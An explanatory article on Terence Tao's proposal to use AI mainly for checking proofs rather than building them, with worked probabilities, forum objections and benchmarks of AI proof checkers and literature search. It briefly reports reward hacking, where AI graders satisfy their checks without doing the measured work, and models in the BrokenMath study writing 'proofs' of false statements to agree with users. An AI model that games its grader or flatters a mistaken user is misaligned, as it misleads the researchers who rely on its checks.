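# Terence Tao's "red team" and "blue team" roles for AI in mathematics

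## What Tao proposed

"Red team" and "blue team" are cybersecurity terms for the people who attack a system and the people who protect it. In July 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao borrowed them to describe roles for AI tools in research. In his usage, the blue team builds something that others will rely on, such as a proof, a program or a secure network, and the red team looks for faults in it. He suggested that because AI tools are unreliable, they may be more useful on the red team than on the blue team, and he attached a condition to each role.

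Tao is a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, and won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2006. He is a prominent advocate of using computers to help with research, and Hartnett's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* describes how he came to that view.

### The thread of July 2025

Tao (2025) made the proposal on 25 July in three linked posts on Mathstodon, a server for mathematicians on the social network Mastodon. The thread is informal, and Tao discusses AI only at the end.

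Tao's first post discusses only security. The blue team builds a secure system, and the red team looks for its vulnerabilities. Tao considers the red team no less essential, because an insecure system can do damage once people use it. He writes that the two roles mirror each other and that mathematicians would call them "dual". In mathematics, two things are dual when swapping them turns a statement about one into a statement about the other. In projective geometry, for instance, swapping points and lines turns "any two points lie on one line" into "any two lines meet in one point". Tao's paired statements are about how bad work affects each team. A blue team's product is only as strong as its weakest link, while contributions to a red team can often simply add up.

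In the first post, Tao concludes from this contrast that unreliable contributors, human or AI, may be more useful on the red team, with experienced members filtering what they report. A blue team can also accommodate them if the red team is "competent enough to catch almost all of the errors". An unreliable critic adds value only when it supplements, rather than replaces, the work of more reliable critics.

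In his second post, Tao applies the distinction to other fields. In software engineering, the blue team writes new code and the red team does the testing and quality assurance. In mathematics, the blue team might come up with speculative ideas for solving a problem. The red team checks the arguments for formal errors and raises heuristic objections, which are reasons to doubt that an approach can work at all, even if no one has found a specific mistake.

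Mathematicians often rely on doubts of that sort. In the essay *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026), Tanya Klowden, who comes from the study of art, and Tao describe a "smell" by which experienced readers judge an argument well before checking its steps. They also recall that in 2011 Edward Nelson announced that the Peano axioms, the standard rules for arithmetic with whole numbers, contradicted one another. Critics pointed out a specific, subtle error in his argument, and Nelson accepted the correction and withdrew the claim. Klowden and Tao tell the story to show how well mathematicians can agree on what counts as a proof, but it is also a fair example of a red team's work.

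Tao calls the two sides in mathematics "optimists" and "pessimists". In his experience, the strongest collaborations have a roughly equal split between them, though he offers no other evidence for this. He has played the optimist in some projects, the pessimist in others and a mixture in others, so the words describe what someone is doing at the time, not necessarily a fixed group of people. A commenter on Hacker News, a forum where programmers discussed the thread, recalled an example from the invention of the RSA encryption scheme. Ronald Rivest and Adi Shamir would come up with ideas, and Leonard Adleman's main role was to find the flaws, which makes the split two to one rather than even.

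In the third post, Tao observes that many proposed uses of AI tools, such as writing code, place them on the blue team. Because the tools are unreliable and opaque, he thinks it may be better to have them criticise, but not directly replace, what human experts on the blue team produce. He elaborated on both problems a year later in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao 2026), an essay from a lecture at that summer's International Congress of Mathematicians. He calls generative AI "ungrounded" because it optimises for output that looks satisfactory, not for the property that this appearance is supposed to indicate. He also describes AI tools as opaque about how they arrive at their solutions, especially when their inner workings are a company secret.

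Tao's evidence in the third post is his own practice. He had found AI useful for additional feedback on text, arguments, code and slides he had written, and he had used it on the post itself. This is one user's experience, and few people can tell a good objection to a mathematical argument from a bad one as well as Tao can. A less expert reader might get much less from the same feedback, or believe the wrong parts.

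### What the two conditions require

People who repeat the proposal as "use AI to check, not to create" lose the conditions, and the conditions do most of the work.

Under Tao's proposal, an unreliable critic must supplement the reliable ones rather than replace them. A journal editor who obtains an AI report on a paper in addition to the usual human reports follows this rule. An editor who drops a human referee because the AI found nothing wrong breaks it, as does an author who skips a last careful reading for the same reason.

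The condition on builders is looser than the slogan suggests, since AI may write the proof or the program as long as the red team behind it catches almost all the errors. Tao puts no figure on "almost all", and the right figure presumably depends on how much harm a surviving error would do. His own use of AI fits this reading. In his 2026 essay, he discloses that AI helped him generate diagrams, autocomplete text and turn his slides into a paper. These are blue-team jobs by the definitions in the thread, but they are small and an author can check the results quickly.

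An AI tool can also change teams in the middle of a task. When it points to a gap in a proof, it is working on the red team. If it then supplies a paragraph to fill the gap, and the author pastes the paragraph in, it has moved to the blue team, and the new paragraph needs the same scrutiny as any other part of the proof.

In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq can do some of that scrutiny. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in its own formal language. Formalisation means translating a statement and its proof from ordinary mathematical prose into that language. In March 2026 Klowden and Tao estimated that formalising a proof typically took five to ten times as long as writing it. By August Tao reported that AI tools for automatic formalisation had significantly sped up verification in many cases. However, the program checks only the statement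 it receives, so someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what it should. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem says that for any whole number *n* greater than 2, no natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*. Mathematicians reading this assume that the natural numbers start at 1. If the formal version lets them start at 0, then *a* = 0, *b* = 1, *c* = 1 is a solution, and an AI tool could produce a formally perfect proof that the theorem is false.

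### How this differs from ordinary usage

Tao's blue team builds a system, whereas a security blue team usually defends one that already exists. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of how organisations test generative AI, describes the traditional division, in which red teams simulate attacks, and blue teams defend against them and propose ways to limit the harm. Klowden and Tao give this conventional meaning in a footnote, where the blue team "defends a system from attackers", but in their main text the blue team builds. *Organization Matters* also found that in practice the same people or units often did both jobs, much as Tao says he has done in mathematics.

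The phrase "AI red-teaming" is more likely to mislead, because it usually means attacking an AI system. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) examines how people have adapted red-teaming, a practice with roots in the military and cybersecurity, to look for weaknesses in generative AI. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* uses the term in the same way, for assessing the risks and testing the safety of the company's own models. Tao instead proposes using AI to test somebody's proof, program or draft.

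### The restatement of March 2026

Klowden and Tao returned to the idea eight months after the thread, in an essay that sorts advice about AI by how far ahead it looks. For the present, they compare AI to vanilla extract, which improves a dish in small amounts and ruins it in large ones, and they consider a grammar check on human-written text a suitable use. The red and blue teams are their proposal for the next stage, in a section headed "The medium-term: AI on the 'red-team'". They expect that opting out will be hard by then because colleagues, students and institutions will be using AI regardless of what any one person decides. A field will need rules to separate responsible uses from irresponsible ones, and Klowden and Tao suggest the two teams as a way to do this.

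In this version, the blue team generates "new content and structures", and the red team verifies, tests or maintains them. Klowden and Tao call it "relatively safe" to have AI review human work for errors or possible improvements, but unsafe to trust AI with any structural blue-team task that goes beyond what the red team can verify.

The thread is mostly about where an unreliable helper would be useful, while the essay is about where one would be safe. The essay also states that the red team may consist of humans or of automated tools such as proof assistants. That widens the range of building that AI may do, because a mathematician with Lean can verify long arguments that no colleague would have the patience to read. However, the section on the red team does not repeat the thread's warning that an unreliable critic must not replace a reliable one. It says only in general terms that AI should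 be a tool or junior partner and not a replacement for human-centred work. A reader who knows the idea only from the essay could conclude that AI review is safe without qualification, which is more than the thread claimed.

Tao repeated the warning in a Stanford talk, *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, saying that AI graders cannot be the primary line of defence against bad papers and can at best be "an additional filter". His reason was reward hacking, in which an AI system finds ways to satisfy its grader without doing what the grader was meant to measure. In his congress essay, Tao takes the same position on journals, though he never mentions red or blue teams. An automatic filter could save human experts time by flagging submissions with inadequate verification, missing attribution or incoherent exposition, as plagiarism detectors flag copied text. He argues that it could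 not replace human referees, because a result also needs acceptance by other mathematicians.

For Klowden and Tao, the medium term ends when the weaknesses of current AI tools "are satisfactorily resolved" and the tools match or exceed expert humans "in all practical dimensions". At that point, they write, the approach of managing risk becomes obsolete. They give no date for this. A system could prove hard theorems and still fall short of this standard, because its blunders matter as much as its successes to a user deciding what to trust. The essay describes AI tools that reach correct answers to complex problems more accurately than human experts but also make blunders such as asserting that all odd numbers are prime.

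Part of Tao's advice might also apply even if AI became reliable. A good enough AI would remove the objection that an AI referee makes too many errors, but it would not remove Tao's argument from acceptance, which concerns what mathematicians do with a result after someone has established that it is correct.

### What Tao did not say

The source to cite for the argument is either the Mathstodon thread or the essay with Klowden. The argument's known connections with Tao's blog, *What's new*, are slight. The thread's second post links to a page of writing advice on the blog about "local" and "global" errors in mathematical papers. A blog post of 29 March 2026 announces the essay and describes it as the unabridged version of an article for a forthcoming companion to the philosophy of mathematics.

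Tao values AI for literature search, but he does not call it red-team work in any of the sources discussed here. OpenAI's *AI is ready for primetime in math and theoretical physics* (2026) reports that he finds current models useful for scanning known methods and connecting a problem to the right literature. The Stanford talk lists literature search among the ways AI has become useful, and he discloses having used AI for it in preparing the congress essay. Klowden and Tao discuss it under intellectual property and citation, well away from their section on the red team. The July posts do not mention it.

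Putting literature search on the red team is therefore an extension of Tao's idea. The extension is partly reasonable, because a useless reference, like a mistaken objection, wastes some of the reader's time but can then be discarded. It fits best when the search could undermine a claim by finding an earlier proof of a supposedly new theorem or a counterexample to it. Searching for methods to use in a new proof is blue-team work.

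## Why unreliable help may be safer in checking than in building

Tao's argument depends on how far a mistake spreads. Set out as premises and a conclusion, it runs roughly like this:

1. Building is often weakest-link work. A proof, a program or a secure system fails if any essential part of it fails.
2. Checking is often additive work. Every real error a critic finds is useful, and someone competent can discard the mistaken objections.
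3. AI tools make mistakes, and their users cannot easily tell which parts of the output are wrong.
4. So a tool with a given error rate usually does less harm as a critic than as a builder, provided that it works alongside reliable critics and does not replace them.

Tao allows an exception for builders whose checkers catch almost all errors. The thread contains no numbers, so the figures in the examples below are made up to show how the argument works.

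### A worked example

Suppose a proof has 20 steps, all of which must be right, and each step independently has a 98% chance of being right. The chance that the whole proof is right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. If a helper who is right 80% of the time does five of the steps, that chance falls to 0.98¹⁵ × 0.80⁵, or about 24%.

An unreliable helper on the red team can improve the result even if it is much worse than the human reviewer it assists. For example, a reviewer might catch 70% of the errors in a proof and an AI tool 30%. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of the errors, so together they catch 79%. But an editor who replaces the reviewer with the tool goes from missing 30% of the errors to missing 70%.

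This calculation counts every wrong step as fatal, although some can be repaired in real mathematics. Klowden and Tao write that mathematicians with good intuition tend to make mostly fixable errors in their proofs, and that a clear overall strategy makes a local error easier to repair. They are less hopeful about AI tools, whose basic mistakes can often make an argument impossible to repair. A fairer calculation would therefore count some of the author's errors as fixable, but fewer of the helper's, which strengthens the case against the helper.

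### How good "almost all" has to be

Of 1,000 proofs written with the unreliable helper, about 242 are right and 758 are wrong. If the checkers accept every correct proof and reject 95% of the wrong ones, they let through 38 wrong proofs, so about 13.5% of the proofs they accept are wrong. Few mathematicians would want to build on a collection in which more than one proof in eight is wrong, even if 95% sounds like "almost all". If the checkers reject 99.9% of the wrong proofs, the share of accepted proofs that are wrong falls to about 0.3%.

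The figure also depends on how good the proofs were before anyone checked them. If the author works alone and gets 67% of proofs right, the same 95% checkers leave only 2.4% of accepted proofs wrong. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, give the general formula. They want to spare human experts from reading large numbers of bad AI-generated solutions without throwing away the rare good ones. Let *p* be the share of candidate solutions that are valid, *c* the share of invalid ones that an automatic checker rejects, and *f* the share of valid ones that it wrongly rejects. For each valid solution that gets through, the number of solutions an expert has to read is

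1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*) / (*p*(1 − *f*)).

With *p* at 0.242, *c* at 0.95 and *f* at zero, this comes to 1.16 solutions read for each valid one, which is equivalent to 13.5% of accepted solutions being wrong. But if only one candidate in 100 is valid, as might happen when an AI system makes many attempts at a hard open problem, the expert using the same checker reads about six solutions for each valid one, and the other five are wrong. Even a checker that rejects 99.9% of the invalid solutions would leave about 9% of the accepted ones wrong. Someone who receives an AI proof that "passed all the checks" therefore has reason to ask how many failed attempts came before it.

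The catch rate also depends on whether a person or an AI tool made the errors. First Proof is a project that tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions are not yet public. Mohammed Abouzaid, a mathematician on its team, told Scientific American (*As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*) that the first round had shown how hard the results could be to check. He found it almost unthinkable that a person who understood the terminology would make some of the mistakes. Referees have spent their careers learning where other people go wrong. A referee who catches 95% of the wrong proofs that colleagues write may catch a smaller share of an AI tool's, especially since, as Tao warns, generative AI is optimised to produce output that looks right.

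### Objections and replies

Most of the public objections to the thread came from programmers, in the Hacker News discussion *Tao on “blue team” vs. “red team” LLMs*. The commenter recipe19 thought the premise about security was wrong and dangerous, because competent defenders assume that any single protection will eventually fail and so build several layers. Another commenter, ants_everywhere, pointed out that a corridor with strong and weak doors in sequence is as strong as its strongest door.

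Others defended Tao. darkwater replied that a locked door and an open window are on the same layer, and a burglar needs only one of them. NitpickLawyer described a company that had a VPN and two-factor authentication but whose outsourced help desk allegedly reset passwords for callers who simply asked. The company's inner layers then detected the intruders, by its own account within about three hours. NitpickLawyer concluded that both sides were right, and the same is true in mathematics. The steps of a single proof are like doors and windows in one wall, because the proof needs every one of them. Referees and proof assistants are further layers, and so is a second proof by a different route. If two independent proofs each have a 24% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is more than 40%, though nobody would know which. Layering is a good reason to have a red team,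 but it does not make a proof with a wrong step valid.

Brainstorming is a harder case for Tao because his thread counts speculative ideas as blue-team work, or building, yet a bad idea does little damage if people drop it. On Hacker News, ants_everywhere described blue-team work as basically brainstorming and thought AI useful on both teams, citing Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve as a system that combines the two roles. The best reply is that the risk depends on whether people rely on the output or treat it as a suggestion. Whether the work is building or checking is only a rough guide to that.

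Even suggestions take work to manage when there are many of them. In his Stanford talk, Tao recalled the Polymath projects, open online collaborations in which dozens of mathematicians would comment on a problem. Most of the directions they proposed came to nothing, which did no harm. The best-known project started from Yitang Zhang's theorem that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million, and lowered that bound to 246. Even small improvements counted as progress. But someone had to moderate hundreds of comments, check the contributions by hand and gently persuade people that their answers were wrong. Tao called this basically a full-time job, and it is one reason the projects gradually stopped.

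Software tests seem to be ideal red-team work for AI, but programmers on Hacker News disagreed about how freely AI should write them. _alternator_ was happy to let AI tools add tests almost indiscriminately, because a wrong test is easy to remove. skdidjdndh called this "extremely wrong and harmful", arguing that when a test fails years later, nobody knows whether the program has a bug or the test was always bad. yojo added that a large suite of brittle tests slows down every later change, and javier_e06 asked who checks the tests, which are code and have bugs of their own.

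These programmers are right about tests, but their point fits Tao's argument if the two roles are distinguished by whether others rely on the output. A reader can discard an error report after one look, but a test stays in the project, and people rely on it to decide whether the program works. Mathematicians rely in a similar way on the shared libraries of definitions that proof assistants use. Klowden and Tao mention the theoretical possibility that someone could "hack" mathematics by subtly changing a key definition in such a library. An AI tool that writes definitions for a checker is therefore building something others rely on, even though the definitions are used for checking.

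False alarms do harm more directly, by taking up the author's time. If an AI tool makes 20 remarks on a paper, one of them identifies a real error, and each takes ten minutes to assess, the author spends 200 minutes to find one error. That time is well spent if the error would have invalidated the main theorem, but not if it was a misplaced comma. False alarms can also get correct papers rejected. If a journal automatically rejected any paper with at least one confirmed objection, and its AI filter wrongly confirmed 5% of mistaken objections, a correct paper that attracted 20 mistaken objections would have a 64% chance of rejection. Under such a rule, checking also becomes weakest-link work, because one wrongly confirmed objection is enough to reject a correct paper. Tao prevents this by requiring experienced people to filter the reports.

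AI can do some of the filtering. Nie and colleagues separate finding possible errors from deciding whether each one is real and serious. In their tests on research-level problems, the same model scored 0.68 when judging a whole solution and 0.90 when judging one specific objection, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across their benchmarks, this method cut the number of invalid solutions needing human review by 46% on average, compared with taking a vote among the model's repeated judgments.

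Voting did worse partly because repeated judgments by one model are not independent. Nie and colleagues found that adding more votes helped at first and then stopped helping. The 79% in the worked example assumes that the reviewer and the tool miss errors independently. If the 30% of errors that the tool catches are all ones the reviewer would have caught anyway, the pair still catches only 70%, but if they are exactly the ones the reviewer misses, the pair catches everything. The tool's catch rate alone is therefore a poor measure of its value as a second reader. The most worrying case is an AI tool checking a proof that the same model wrote, because whatever led it to write a false step may also lead it to accept one.

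The hardest objection to answer is that people may stop checking once a tool does it for them. Even a partial drop in effort can matter. In the worked example, the reviewer alone catches 70% of the errors. If the reviewer relaxes and catches less than about 57%, the reviewer and the tool together catch fewer errors than the reviewer did alone.

Signs of this have already appeared on the Erdős problems website, which collects questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. People have begun posting AI-assisted solutions there with a note that the draft has passed several AI checks but that they have no time to verify it themselves. In the Stanford talk, Tao called such a note very typical and said there was a backlog of about 20. He blamed incentives more than laziness, because the person who posts a solution has claimed the credit and leaves others to verify it. In his congress essay, Tao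 adds that some submitters say they are not qualified to check what they have posted. These posts violate his condition that AI should supplement reliable critics, but the condition gives people no incentive to follow it.

### Who responded

No named mathematician appears to have answered Tao's July thread in print. Programmers responded to it on Hacker News, and the grugq (2025), a security newsletter, reproduced its opening four days after Tao posted it. Several mathematicians have published views on related questions that are compatible with Tao's position but are not replies to it.

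*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, collects some mathematicians' views on using AI. Martin Hairer recommends adversarial checking, tracing sources, rewriting material in the author's own words, and disclosing AI use that affects the mathematics. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, uses AI to speed up routine work and checks the output independently. In Tao's terms, the AI is on the blue team and a human is on the red team. Hugo Duminil-Copin said in an interview published in December 2025 that AI was useful mainly for writing and transcription. The survey's sample was chosen deliberately, so it cannot show what most mathematicians think.

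A mathematician takes a stricter position in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, vowing never to trust a language model for a proof they cannot verify themselves. The essay recommends proof assistants as the remedy.

### Would 99% correct be good enough?

In *The Shape of Math To Come*, Alex Kontorovich (2025) reaches a stricter conclusion from similar reasoning. He is a number theorist at Rutgers University and discloses that he advises the organisation behind Lean. He calculates that an argument of 1,000 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, has about a 0.004% chance of being right throughout. He accepts that better AI might overcome this, but he would not rely even on a system that wrote 100 research papers a day, 99 of them entirely correct. To find the bad paper he would have to read all 100, and checking a research paper may not be much easier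 than writing one.

Kontorovich answers the objection that the published literature may itself be no better than 99% correct. He says that readers can judge human papers by signals such as the quality of the exposition and the handling of awkward cases, whereas a hundred papers a day from a single source would all look equally trustworthy. He quotes Kevin Buzzard, another advocate of formal proof, who is less motivated to read a paper generated by "something who believed that what they are writing is plausible". Kontorovich would happily use a system that produced only ten papers a year if each came with a formally verified proof and he could read the formal statements well enough to know what had been proved.

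He thinks that even 99.999% accuracy would not be enough without a way to tell the good papers from the bad, but this goes too far. If a theorem depends on 50 papers, the chance that all of them are sound is only about 60% at 99% accuracy. At 99.999% it is 99.95%, and mathematicians already build on work that is less certain than that. His argument is convincing for a tool that is wrong once in 100 papers, but much less so for one that is wrong once in 100,000, provided that someone has established that rate on comparable work.

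Kontorovich would still read the unverified papers for ideas, approaches and possible connections, even if he could not build on their theorems.

### Questions to ask about a tool

Tao has not published a checklist. The following questions are an inference from his argument and the objections to it.

- **Does anyone rely on the output as it stands?** An AI-written lemma in a private notebook is a suggestion. Once the author submits it in a paper, other people's work may depend on it.
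- **Who or what checks it?** Another run of the same model is a weak answer. "Somebody on the forum" is weaker, unless somebody has agreed to do it.
- **How much do the checkers catch?** The figure should come from errors like the ones this tool makes, and it means little without some idea of how many of the tool's attempts are wrong.
- **What do false alarms cost, and who pays?** An author preparing a major paper may gladly spend an afternoon on 20 remarks. An unpaid referee who receives the same 20 remarks may not.
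- **Does the tool add to human review or replace it?** Keeping a human reviewer on the list does not settle this. If the reviewer skims the paper because an AI tool has already passed it, the tool has replaced part of the review.

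## Using AI to check proofs and search the literature

In June 2023 a reader of Tao's blog asked whether AI models could help with peer review by spotting errors that human referees miss. Tao replied that he did not expect unassisted error checking to be feasible soon, though AI tools could already summarise a paper's main results and the methods used to prove them. Two years later he was recommending AI for the red team. Tests since then partly support his change of mind. AI tools find many real errors in proofs, including some that specialists had overlooked for months, but they still miss too many for anyone to trust a proof just because the AI found no errors in it.

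### Asking for errors

An author who accepts Tao's conditions could use an AI critic like this:

1. Give the tool the whole draft, including the definitions and any earlier results that the proof uses.
2. Ask for specific suspected errors, with the step that fails and the reason. A counterexample is ideal, because a reader can check it without trusting the tool.
3. Have someone who knows the subject confirm or dismiss each report before anyone changes the paper.
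4. If the tool reports nothing, carry on as if nobody had checked the draft.

The last step is stricter than probability theory requires. Suppose 30% of similar drafts contain a serious error, and the tool catches 60% of such errors and never raises a false alarm. A clean report then lowers the chance of a serious error to about 15%. But authors rarely know the catch rate for papers like their own, and 15% is still a high risk for a theorem that other people will use.

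*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a case in which AI reviewers missed a serious error in a proof. GPT-6 Pro drafted the proof, of a conjecture, for a manuscript by Q. Tang, and OpenAI's Codex reviewed it. Another AI checker, OSVerify, then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro fixed it, and ChatGPT and Codex checked the new version three more times without reporting a problem. OSVerify then found another error, which invalidated the repaired proof. GPT-6 Pro, ChatGPT and Codex all came from OpenAI, so they may have been prone to missing the same errors.

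### Catch rates and false alarms

Solutions to competition problems are the easiest proofs to use in a controlled test, because they are short and have known answers. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had three leading models solve 80 recent olympiad-level problems. Human experts spent more than 500 hours marking every step of 200 solutions, counting a step as wrong if it depended on an earlier mistake. Then 29 AI checkers marked the same solutions.

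GPT-5 did best, rejecting 94% of the solutions that contained an error and 14% of the correct ones. Weak checkers failed mainly by approving nearly everything. GPT-4.1, for example, rejected only 20% of the wrong solutions. When asked for the first wrong step, even GPT-5 identified it correctly in only 63% of the wrong solutions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better when they had to give a verdict on every step, but some weaker models did worse. An author using a strong model should therefore ask it for a verdict on each step of the proof.

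Research papers are longer and leave out more of the routine reasoning. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a collection of 83 papers from several sciences with 91 errors that the papers' own authors had acknowledged. The best model, OpenAI's o3, caught 21% of the errors, and only about 6% of its reports, or one in 16, matched a known error.

A year later the results looked much better. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) tested the tool on 29 equation and proof errors in SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. A single pass by Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 55% of the errors, while the tool, running on the same model, caught 90%. The tool divides a paper into sections, uses more computing on the harder ones, and has separate AI agents review each section. It then combines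 their reports, using web search to catch invented papers and theorems. In one paper on Banach spaces, the single pass accepted a false claim, while the tool constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

The rise from 21% to 90% overstates the progress. Google tested its own product on a subset of SPOT that suits a reasoning model, and its grader was more lenient than the original, accepting equivalent descriptions of an error. In the 2025 study, o3 had already caught 63% of equation and proof errors when given four attempts. The papers' authors had also publicly acknowledged these errors, so a newer model could have seen some of the corrections in training. The 90% figure measures only the share of errors caught, and there is no matching figure for false alarms.

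*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reported weaker results. It tested two checkers on mathematics papers whose authors had later posted a correction to a flawed lemma, theorem or proposition. Even with eight runs per paper, both checkers missed roughly 40% of the known errors. They also reported several errors per paper that matched no known one, although some of those may have been real errors that the authors had not noticed. Until there is better evidence, it is safer for authors to assume a catch rate closer to 60% than 90%.

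### Is AI better at checking than at proving?

In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the same models on writing and checking proofs. The models wrote proofs for 245 problems, ranging from undergraduate exercises to doctoral qualifying exams, and judged 888 AI-written proofs that experts had already marked. The two tests shared 31 of the qualifying-exam problems, so the models' writing and checking can be compared directly on those. In the table, a model gets credit for catching a wrong proof only if its explanation also agrees with the experts'.

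| Model | Problems proved | Wrong proofs caught | Valid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest setting) | 62% | 64% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51% | 47% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 63% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | 41% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6% | 32% | 4% |

The strongest models were not clearly better at checking proofs than at writing them. GPT-5.5 did about equally well at both, and Claude Opus 4.8 was slightly worse at catching errors than at writing proofs. These figures give little support to the argument that AI should be used on the red team because checking is easier.

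Tao's argument depends on the consequences of a failure, so it holds even if checking proofs is no easier than writing them. If GPT-5.5 writes the proofs, 38% of them are wrong, and someone has to find out which. If it reviews a human's proofs and misses 36% of the wrong ones, the author is no worse off than without the review, as long as the author keeps checking. The bottom row fits his argument best, because that model could prove almost nothing but still caught about a third of the wrong proofs and rejected few valid ones.

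The comparison covers only 91 proofs, which Kong and colleagues chose because an AI checker had found them hard to judge. Everyday errors may be easier to catch, and stronger models have come out since.

GPT-5.5's high rate of false alarms is less serious than it looks, because nearly all of its wrong rejections across the full set of 888 proofs came from being too strict. For example, it sometimes treated a conventional omission as a real gap, an objection that an expert can dismiss in a minute.

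An earlier study, *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), found a similar mismatch between writing proofs and grading them. Models answered olympiad-style problems, and human experts graded the answers. On the harder set of problems, a Gemini Deep Think model earned 66% of the available marks and o3 only about 20%. The models then sorted 1,000 solutions into four grades, from correct to incorrect. Gemini chose the right grade 50% of the time and o3 54%, compared with about 25% for guessing. The two tasks were scored on different scales, so the results can't establish which is easier, but o3's large disadvantage in writing proofs disappeared when it graded them.

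Pandit and colleagues conclude that checking a solution is easier than writing one. They had each of the three models that wrote the solutions mark its own steps, and the share it marked correctly was usually higher than the share it had got right. This is a weak test, because a model that gets 58% of its steps right and then approves all of them has also marked 58% correctly. A higher score shows only that the model rejected more wrong steps than correct ones.

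Training a model specifically to check proofs helps. Kong and colleagues trained one on expert annotations and ran it eight times on each proof, accepting the proof only if all eight runs accepted it. On 94 proofs not used in training, it rejected 85% of the invalid ones and accepted 79% of the valid ones. If half of a batch of proofs were valid, about 16% of those it accepted would still be wrong, so it does not meet Tao's requirement that a checker catch "almost all" errors before AI may build. Rejecting a proof on any single objection did help, whereas Pandit and colleagues saw almost no improvement when they took a majority vote over repeated runs of a small model.

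### When the statement itself is false

Sometimes the theorem itself is false, so no repair to the proof can work. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) turned 504 competition problems into plausible false statements and asked models to prove them. One original problem asks for all functions satisfying a certain equation, and the false version asks for a proof that a nonzero solution exists.

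GPT-5, the best of ten models, produced a "proof" for 29% of the false statements, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so for 70%. On the problems that required a written proof, GPT-5 accepted 22% of the false statements when it could solve the original problem and 48% when it could not. It was therefore more likely to agree with a mistaken user on problems that were too hard for it, which is often where the user most needs a critic.

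These models were told to prove something, and they might have done better if asked to look for errors. But an author who believes a lemma will naturally ask for help proving it. Asking first whether the lemma is true, and for a counterexample if it is not, gives the tool a chance to report that the lemma is false. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a successor, BrokenArXiv, drawn from recent research papers.

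### Trials before submission

Google offered its AI reviewer, the Paper Assistant Tool, to authors submitting to two large conferences: STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, in November 2025, and ICML, a machine-learning conference, in January 2026. The tool reviewed more than 4,700 submissions. Only the authors saw the reports, and the conferences did not use the tool in their decisions.

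In total, 124 STOC authors and 733 ICML authors replied to the follow-up surveys. About 12% of the STOC respondents and 35% of the ICML respondents said the tool had found significant errors in their theoretical results that took more than an hour to fix. One author described "an embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months", and fixing it took seven or eight pages of new or changed technical content. Vijay Vazirani, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, said the tool had found a subtle but fatal bug in his algorithm, which he fixed in time.

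People who liked the tool may have been more likely to answer, so these percentages probably do not hold for all submissions. But the surveys offer some evidence for Tao's view of checking as additive work. Only 56% of the STOC respondents said the feedback was mostly or entirely factual, yet 97% said they would use the tool again. Authors seem willing to tolerate many mistaken objections when they can discard them privately.

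AI also writes formal peer reviews, sometimes without permission. Jayaram and colleagues report that the AAAI conference added a clearly labelled AI review to every main-track submission for 2026. They also cite an analysis by Pangram which found that 21% of the reviews for another conference, ICLR 2026, were written entirely by AI, against the conference's rules. The labelled reviews meet Tao's condition, but an undisclosed AI review may replace a human critic without the editor knowing.

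### Errors in expert work

AI review has also turned up errors in material that experts had already checked. FrontierMath is the research group Epoch AI's set of 350 difficult problems for testing and comparing AI models. According to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI revised 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the set. The first figure counts only fatal errors, so the difference between the two doesn't measure how many errors the AI-assisted review missed.

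*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that OSVerify also found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven preprints in which OpenAI claimed progress on major problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the preprints' main conclusions survived revision. Such examples show what a good AI critic can find, but do not measure how often it fails.

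### Searching the literature

Positive results from a literature search are also much easier to check than negative ones. If an AI tool reports that a 1975 paper contains a certain theorem, a mathematician can find the paper, compare the theorem's assumptions with the problem and read the proof. This may take an afternoon, but it does not require trusting the tool. If the tool finds nothing, the theorem may still exist under different terminology, in another language, in an unindexed scan, or as a remark in a paper about something else.

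In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, noticed that problem 339 on the Erdős problems website looked too easy to still be open. GPT-5 found that mathematicians had solved it about 20 years earlier. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then ran thousands of queries. In all, they found published solutions to ten problems that the site listed as open, and significant partial results on eleven others. For problem 827, they also found a paper that corrected an error in Erdős's argument.

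Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the Erdős Problems website, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that "open" on his site means only that he does not know of a paper solving the problem, and that GPT-5 had found papers he had not known about. Weil deleted the post.

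Bloom was right about the announcement, but the searches were still useful. They corrected the public record and could keep other people from working on problems already solved. The episode also shows that a problem listed as open on a website may already have been solved, so an AI proof of it may not be new.

After these successes, Tao helped start an effort to search systematically for literature on the problems and post the results on the site, including cases where the tools had found nothing. Klowden and Tao write that this was valuable, but that the search tools began to use the posted reports as authoritative sources, which interfered with later attempts to find literature the first search had missed. They compare this to "citogenesis", the cartoonist Randall Munroe's joking name for circular citation.

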